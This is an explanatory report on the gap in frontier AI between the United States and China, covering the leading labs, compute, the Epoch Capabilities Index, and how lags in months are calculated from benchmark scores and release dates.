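# The US–China gap in frontier AI: capability, computing power and investment

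## The labs, the models and what the gap refers to

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and newer systems that write software or do office work with little supervision. The best American models have led the best Chinese ones since 2023. Most broad estimates put the lag between the best American model and the best Chinese one at four to nine months. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. In practice, the term covers models that companies have announced, because outsiders can seldom test unannounced ones.

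### The labs

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) began as AI companies. Google, whose research arm Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, fund their models from older, very profitable businesses. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) treats the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

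The Chinese field is more crowded, and its companies have more unusual origins. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, spun off DeepSeek in July 2023. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and MiniMax are start-ups. The others are large technology companies: Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider whose model team is called Qwen; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat; and Xiaomi, a phone maker that released its first MiMo model only in 2025. According to Gul, within twelve months MiMo handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models.

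Gul sees this breadth as a strength, since the failure of one or two companies would not take China out of the race, and the next strong model may come from a company nobody was watching. The point about resilience is fair, but breadth does less to reduce the lag, which compares only the best model on each side. The labs also have to divide a scarce supply of chips among themselves.

### Training, inference and compute

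A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, has about three trillion of them. Training sets these numbers. In the first phase, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then improves narrower skills. For example, the model may attempt a programming problem many times while the software reinforces whatever led to code that runs. Inference means using the model to produce answers, and each fragment of an answer requires a new calculation with the weights.

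OpenAI and Anthropic have shifted much of their computing power from pre-training to post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the two labs' combined computing power in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. Comparing only pre-training runs would now miss most of what these labs do with their chips.

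Compute is the computing power that training and inference consume, or the stock of chips that supplies it. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. For a training run the total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

As a round-number illustration, 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at 40% of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. A shortage of chips can therefore delay training. In principle, a lab with half as many chips can complete the same run in twice the time, but it can't use those chips for experiments or customers during the run.

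AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. A chip's speed also depends on its memory, because the weights must travel from there to the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, and without enough of it the processor has to wait for data. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at up to 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At that speed, reading the whole memory takes about 13 thousandths of a second. Inference has to read the weights again for each new fragment of text, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does.

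### The best models at the end of 2026

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a person or a program can grade. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, tests how well a model works on its own in a computer's command line. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on this test, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* cautions that nobody had yet independently checked Moonshot's results. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and developers choose which scores to advertise.

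Chinese models compare less well on combined scores. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, and in late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model with 47. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google claimed 61 points for Gemini 4 Neon, so the American lead was not limited to one company.

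Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos lacks those blocks, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted.

| Company | Leading model | Release (2026) | Weights |
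|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Neon | November | closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra | September | closed |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | open |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | November | closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August | open |

The two industries differ in how they release their models, as the last column of the table shows. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, although a model with three trillion parameters needs very powerful hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or an API, which lets other programs connect to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight. The technology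 specialist Alvin Graylin argued in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that this gets developers around the world to test and improve them.

That habit is weakening. In July Alibaba said it planned to publish the weights of its Qwen3.8 Max. In November it did not publish those of the newer Qwen4-Max, as Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) notes, and said a smaller version would come later. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of future models if it cannot show a margin of safety against grave risks, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's online service will not count as approval to release it for download.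 DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold the weights of any particular model.

This change makes the gap harder to measure. Some estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which was close to comparing China with the United States when the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones American. The comparison becomes a poorer proxy for the national gap once Chinese companies close their flagship models and American start-ups such as Thinking Machines release open-weight ones.

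### Capability, compute and money

"The gap" can refer to what the models can do, how much computing power each country's labs have, or how much money those labs earn and raise. Only the capability gap is a lag in the sense used above. The three gaps affect one another, but any of them can change without the others changing.

The capability gap can hold steady or even shrink while the compute gap is large and growing, because capability and compute grow on different scales. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires a multiple of the compute that the previous step required. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the multiple is ten. Then a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute is one step behind, other things being equal, and a lab with half the compute is only about a third of a step behind. Other things are rarely equal,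 since the trailing lab can copy methods that the leader has already discovered.

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot had a strong model and fast-growing revenue, but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe. Its annual recurring revenue, which is subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, was about $300 million in June and passed $1 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures in NDTV's report and in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). In between, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after it launched Kimi K3, because demand had pushed its computing capacity close to the limit.

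Companies can also lose some access to chips while their funding stays the same. In November, after the US government tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, Reuters reported that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found spare capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which Chinese customers could no longer readily use.

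Qian adds that American debate also uses the same word for differences in electricity, data, talent and the spread of AI through the economy. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but does not make up for a shortage of chips. Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint on China's computing power. Readers of forecasts can easily mistake a Chinese lead in power generation or in downloads of open-weight models for evidence about the frontier.

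### How the perceived gap moved

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Chinese companies had no comparable product and appeared to be years behind. DW puts the gap at "up to five years" but gives no date or method for the figure, so it is better evidence of how people perceived the gap than of its actual size.

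On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only the previous September, and R1 came close to it in mathematics and programming. The release caused alarm, as much about cost as about quality. DeepSeek had put the training cost of V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.6 million, and reporters compared this with the billions that OpenAI was spending. *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI* (Shah, 2025) still made this comparison ten months later. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value after the release.

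The cost comparison was poor because DeepSeek's figure covered only the chip time for the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, while OpenAI's billions paid for a whole company. DeepSeek's hardware deserved more attention than it got. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* describes how DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version with slower connections between chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first restrictions. R1 was real evidence that a Chinese lab could get close to the frontier with modest resources, but weak evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

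Kimi K3 caused a second shock in July 2026. Within hours of its launch, it became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a widely watched ranking, and NDTV reported that many in Silicon Valley were comparing it with DeepSeek. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. The belief that China was catching up lasted into the autumn. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

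Seven weeks later, at the end of November, the discussion had reversed, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It cited tighter chip rules, stronger American defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and a jump in capability among the American labs. The nine-month figure was a projection that depended on those defences slowing Chinese labs down. Artificial Analysis had also changed the make-up of its index in the preceding weeks, and that alone had set the Chinese models back slightly.

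Release dates explain some of this reversal. The gap seems to close when a strong Chinese model appears, then seems to open again when Anthropic and Google release their next models, as they did in November. Qian observes that evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, even while commentators described China as catching up or about to win. It adds to the confusion that the gap can be measured as either a difference in scores or a delay. The same 3 percent difference in scores can amount to a delay of one month or nine, depending on how fast American scores were rising when they passed the Chinese level.

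## How a lag in months is calculated

A lag in months compares the dates when American and Chinese models reach the same level of performance. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the American frontier reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. If a Chinese model released in July performs as well as the best American model of the previous February, the backward-looking lag is five months. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long Chinese labs will take to reach the level that the American frontier has now. Published figures usually refer to the backward-looking lag, which can be calculated from scores and release dates.

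The backward-looking lag equals the time Chinese labs will need to reach the current American level only if both countries improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the best Chinese model is 7 points behind on some scale and American scores have risen by 14 points a year. The American frontier passed the Chinese level six months ago, so that is the backward-looking lag. If Chinese scores also rise by 14 points a year, Chinese labs will also need six months to gain those 7 points. If their scores rise by only 10 points a year, they will need more than eight months.

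The two measures also diverge when an American lab makes a sudden jump in capability. The forward-looking lag grows at once because Chinese labs have more ground to make up. The backward-looking lag stays the same that day because it depends on when the frontier passed the present Chinese level, which the jump does not change. The new models from Anthropic and Google in November 2026 made Chinese models look further behind without lengthening the backward-looking lag.

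The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both lags soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The backward-looking lag was about five months and the forward-looking lag was eleven. The forward-looking lag runs from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when the analyst's trend line for Chinese models reaches the same score. It would be less than eight months if counted from the release of Kimi K3, so a forward-looking lag is hard to interpret without its starting date.

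### Bracketing and trend lines

Labs release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. Analysts deal with this in two ways.

Bracketing uses the two American record-holders that scored just below and just above the Chinese model. The American frontier passed the Chinese level between their releases, so the lag is at most the time since the weaker American model's release and at least the time since the stronger one's. An analyst who wants a single number can interpolate by assuming that the frontier rose steadily between the two releases.

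The alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the two lines are at the same score. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. However, the result depends on the type of curve the analyst chooses, and a smooth line hides sudden changes of pace. A single strong Chinese release also moves the line only a little, because the line must also fit the weaker models before it. This limits the effect of a fluke on the estimate, but it also makes the estimate slow to reflect a real change.

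### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Both methods need a scale that covers every model involved, and a single benchmark seldom provides one for long. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Developers also choose different benchmarks for their announcements, which leaves gaps in any table of results.

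Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around these problems. The ECI gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A student's mark depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the exam. If enough students have sat more than one of the exams, a statistician can estimate the two separately.

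Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same idea to models and benchmarks. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI, and difficulty and slope are properties of the benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates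 models of similar strength better than WeirdML, but over a narrower range of capability.

Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores as input, not release dates, developers or compute. A Bayesian model estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, with a range of plausible values for each. An AI model's published ECI is the average of its range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. An AI model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores close to 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability.

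Models with different sets of tests can land on one scale because the formula also works in reverse:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 25% on ARC-AGI. The formula puts them at about 150 and 140 points, so they can be compared even though they have never been run on the same test. This works only if other models have been run on both tests, because their results show how hard WeirdML is relative to ARC-AGI. Many tests can be linked this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method and was written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, calls this "stitching" and uses it to compare models from different years. In practice, a model has several scores that don't quite agree, and the estimate is a compromise between them.

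The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The ECI is useful for calculating lags partly because its record scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found this pattern even though the method uses no dates. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step. American labs built every model that set a record in that period.

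One objection is that a single number hides differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because Epoch AI had found a second pattern in benchmark scores, which it called "Claudiness". According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing efficient programs for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The ECI lag averages over such differences, so it can be wrong about any particular skill.

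A more technical objection is that a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the nearly straight ECI trend with the exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. It argues that the two are the same trend plotted on different axes, and that neither axis really measures capability. This barely affects bracketing, which needs only the order of the models. Stretching part of the scale would not change which two American models are the neighbours. The objection matters more for interpolation, trend lines and any conversion of points into months, because they assume that progress in points has been steady.

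Flaws in the benchmarks also affect every method. Developers can train their models to do well on known tests, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Most Chinese models have been open-weight, so their lag may be longer than their scores suggest.

### The calculation for Kimi K3

scaling01 first tried to infer an ECI score for Kimi K3 from its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and got 158.3. Early benchmark results from Epoch AI then made a direct calculation possible. Together with some of Moonshot's own results, they gave a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The difference between the two estimates is almost 3 points, which is worth more than two months at the recent American pace.

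On the ECI scores available in July, 155.5 put Kimi K3 just above GPT-5.3-Codex and further below GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released these models on 5 February and 5 March 2026. The rest is counting days:

- From 5 February to 16 July is 161 days, or 5.3 months.
- From 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or 4.4 months.

The backward-looking lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolation puts it near the upper end, because Kimi K3's score was much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex's. The analyst's trend lines give a longer lag of 6.1 months.

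The bracket is less than a month wide only because OpenAI released two record-setting models four weeks apart. Its width doesn't reflect the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. The 90% interval for that score is 4.3 points wide, which corresponds to about 3.7 months at a rate of 14 points a year. The American scores are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's September table, the interval for GPT-5.3-Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7 and the one for GPT-5.4 Pro from 156.1 to 161.2. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the three models is somewhat uncertain.

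The number of months that one ECI point represents also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, the same 4.3 points would equal almost nine months. A given gap in points therefore meant a much longer delay in 2023 than it does now.

### How revised scores move the bracket

Epoch AI recalculates all scores together whenever new results come in. According to its *FAQ*, a model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested that model again. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's table with data up to December 2025 and 146.5 in the September 2026 table. At 14 points a year, the difference equals more than a month and a half.

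Comparing Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 with the American scores in the September table would place the model between GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1 points, released on 11 December 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (156.2 points). The bracket would move to between 5.3 and 7.1 months.

Most of that movement comes from mixing editions. Scores near the frontier generally rose between July and September. Claude Fable 5, for example, went from about 160 points to 162.5. Kimi K3 also rose, to 157.3 in the September table. Using September scores for both sides gives the original bracket again.

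| Score used for Kimi K3 | American scores used | Nearest American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155.5 (July, preliminary) | July | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| 155.5 (July, preliminary) | September | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3 to 7.1 |
| 157.3 (September) | September | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The middle row is included as a warning, not as an estimate. Editions are not strictly comparable, and the method can change between them. Epoch AI estimated uncertainty in the September table by repeatedly resampling the data, but now uses the Bayesian model described above.

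The September table allows a cleaner estimate of the uncertainty because it includes a trend line for the American frontier. That line reaches 157.3 points around 10 February 2026, about five months before the release of Kimi K3. The table's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the line reaches those levels 7.3 and 3.1 months before the release. "About five months" is a fair summary of the lag, but three or seven months would also fit the scores.

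Epoch AI uses a variant of bracketing to calculate its long-run average lag, which is seven months since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that score, treating scores within 1 point of each other as equal. With the September scores, this method gives a lag of 4.4 months for Kimi K3 on its release day, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.2 points higher, just outside the margin. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, the two models would have counted as equal. The lag would then have been 2.8 months, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Because a small difference in score can change a single day's result this much, an average over several years is steadier.

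The average is also likely to exceed the lag on the day a new best Chinese model is released, because the lag then grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Comparing Kimi K3's release-day lag with the seven-month average would therefore exaggerate how much the Chinese labs had caught up. All of these calculations use public release dates, and using the dates when labs finished their models can give a different lag.

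### Why a percentage gap is not a delay

Converting a figure such as China Daily's 3 percent into months requires knowing which test it comes from and where the models are on that test's curve. The table below, calculated with the ECI formula, shows how much this matters. The stronger model is always 7 ECI points ahead, which is a lag of six months if scores rise by 14 points a year.

| ECI of the two models | Expected scores on ARC-AGI | Expected scores on WeirdML |
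|---|---|---|
| 142 and 149 | 33% and 68% | 43% and 57% |
| 160 and 167 | 96% and 99% | 76% and 85% |

The same six-month lag can appear as a gap of 35 percentage points on ARC-AGI or of only 3. No model can score above 100%, so the gap shrinks as the best models approach that limit. A narrowing gap may mean only that the test has become too easy.

Combined indices with a maximum score have a similar problem, and their results also depend on which tests they include. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5 at 60 on its Intelligence Index, putting the Chinese model 5 percent behind. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28 percent behind the leader in the late-November scores that Tom's Hardware reported, but the index had changed since July, so the two percentages cannot show how much the lag grew.

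Even with one fixed version of an index, an analyst should first find the models that score just above and below the one being measured, rather than compare scores as percentages. In July, Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 60. scaling01 used these two as the neighbours of Kimi K3 and calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with about five months on the ECI. Both lags are valid, and they differ because the indices measure different things. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, which makes it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. Kimi K3 was strongest in those areas.

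Percentages make even less sense for Elo ratings, which come from chess. Leaderboards such as Arena show people two answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and turn the votes into ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the stronger model only about 56% of the time. Expressed as a percentage of the leader's rating, the lead depends on where the leaderboard's designers set zero, which is arbitrary. If the leader has a rating of 1,500, 39 points is 2.6% of it, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut this to 1.6% without changing any votes.

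To convert a rating lead into a lag in months, an analyst looks up when the best American model last had the Chinese model's current rating on the same leaderboard. A 39-point lead is equivalent to about four months if American ratings have been rising by 10 points a month, and about one month if they have been rising by 40.

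## What combined benchmark scores show

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the lag never fell below four months and once reached 14. The longest lag came early, when each ECI point took longer to gain than it does now. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat its score until May 2024.

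The average is less informative about the present. Epoch AI's data end in December 2025. No Chinese model had by then passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier, so on a strict count the lag was at least eight months. The data also leave out the Chinese models that attracted so much attention in 2026. For those, the best evidence on the ECI is still the lag of about five months that scaling01 calculated when Kimi K3 came out in July.

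Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Alibaba's Qwen4-Max appears to have an ECI score yet. Inferring one from Artificial Analysis's index would be unreliable, as scaling01's first estimate for Kimi K3 showed.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI has also measured how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. This is only a proxy for the US–China lag, because American companies publish weights too. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, on the ECI. For about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September, open-weight models had no lag, while the best Chinese model was still at least four months behind.

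Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models, from October 2025, put the average since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. That is half the US–China average on the same index for almost the same period. Meta's models account for part of the difference. Epoch AI also counted an open-weight model as having caught up whenever the difference in scores was not statistically significant, and it averaged over points on the scale instead of over days. The 14 months it took to match GPT-4 covered many days but few points, so they weigh less.

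The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and gives an average lag of four months. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. It used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raised the average lag to six months.

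The six-month figure fits better with the average difference of 8 points. At 14 points a year, American labs take almost seven months to gain that much. The increase from three months to four between the two estimates is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the method also changed.

In the first half of 2026, the gap between open and closed models was a good proxy for the gap between China and the US. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's table were Chinese, and Alibaba's closed models scored below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. Released on 20 April, K2.6 scored 151.6 points, between GPT-5 (150.0 points, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 points, November 2025), so it was 5.0 to 8.4 months behind US models. Kimi K3's range in July was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The two ranges overlap slightly, but they suggest that the gap on the ECI narrowed somewhat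 between April and July.

The proxy has since become worse, partly because Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from the training of the downloadable version of K3.1 Pro, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In Moonshot's own test on recently discovered software vulnerabilities, the full model solved 90.5% of the tasks and the downloadable version solved 81.0%. Tests of the published weights will therefore underestimate what Moonshot can build, at least in cybersecurity.

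### The GLM-5.3 and Mozilla figures

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares models on the Cyber ECI, a separate index for cybersecurity skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the index, and its score matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is a broader claim than Epoch AI made.

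The figure therefore measures the lag in one skill and can't confirm an estimate of general capability, even though the numbers are similar. But it does agree with other evidence on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

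The same Tom's Hardware article cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. The article does not explain how Mozilla made the estimate, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open-source software. The article's nine-month projection for Chinese models starts from Mozilla's range, which is for open-weight models in general.

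### Scores that suggest near parity

Two measurements from 2026 make the countries look almost equal. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, compared the top ratings on Arena in March. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, so the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two.

The Arena result is informative about chatbots, but it deserves less weight than the ECI as an estimate of the national lag in general capability. Many questions that people ask a chatbot are easy for both models, so voters have to choose by tone, length or layout. We should expect close votes on those questions even if one model is much better at hard problems. Votes on single answers are also weak evidence of whether a model can work on a task for hours without losing track.

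The second measurement comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes his report of 5 October, which put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. China Daily's 3 percent, published four days after Lea's report, appears to be the same figure.

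The trend over the year is evidence of improvement on LiveBench, provided that the benchmark stayed the same. The 3 percent gap is harder to interpret. If the scores are percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9% of them and Anthropic's model lost 16.6%, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more marks. V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea warned that such rankings shift. Converting the gap into months would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1, which the report on his findings does not give.

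Artificial Analysis's index showed a much larger gap in the same month. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, according to kv.by, or roughly 46 against 58. V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model, so it must have been at least 20 percent behind the leader on this index, compared with 3 percent on LiveBench.

### Artificial Analysis's index during 2026

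Artificial Analysis's index produced some of the smallest gaps of the year and also the largest. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the index in June, based on the February release of a comparable Western model. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2.

Reports of GLM-5.2's rank also varied. Hindustan Times placed it fourth on the index, and Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) had it fifth by early July. *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, put it in the top three, next to the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. A model with unchanged capabilities can lose places when a rival releases another version, and it places higher if the ranking counts companies instead of models.

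The gap almost disappeared in July, when Kimi K3 scored within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 and within 2 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. scaling01's shorter estimate of the lag, little more than a month, is based on these scores.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came equally close in October. It scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56) and Meta's Muse Wonder Full (56). Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the backward-looking lag was again little more than a month. Five weeks later, the gap had grown from 3 points to 18, with K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

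In between, American labs released stronger models and Artificial Analysis revised the index. Revisions can change a model's score substantially even when the model stays the same. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July but only 44 on the version of the index in use in October, and K3.1 Pro lost 8 points between October and late November.

The November revision seems to have lowered some models' scores more than others, which can change the lag. In October no OpenAI model scored above K3.1 Pro. By late November OpenAI was ahead of it, according to Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI's leading model was still GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If Astra is the model that moved ahead, the revision reversed the order of the two and lengthened the backward-looking lag to at least two months, even though neither model had changed.

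Tom's Hardware attributes some of the Chinese decline to tests such as Omniscience, which penalises models for inventing facts, a known weakness of Chinese models. In July Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 answered more knowledge questions correctly than its predecessor (46%, up from 33%), but its hallucination rate had also risen, from 39% to 51%. An index that gives more weight to hallucination will show a larger gap, and will be more useful to many users.

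The rest of the 18 points is American progress. To separate that progress from the effect of the revision, an analyst would need the November score of a model that was also in the October ranking, such as Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 were still 3 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, the other 15 points would be progress since October. If it were 10 points ahead, 7 points would come from the revision and 8 from progress.

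### Why the results differ

The table lists the main estimates from published tests. Scores in the last column give the Chinese model first.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | best Chinese and best American model | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to October 2025 | open-weight and closed models | ECI | 3.5 months |
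| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
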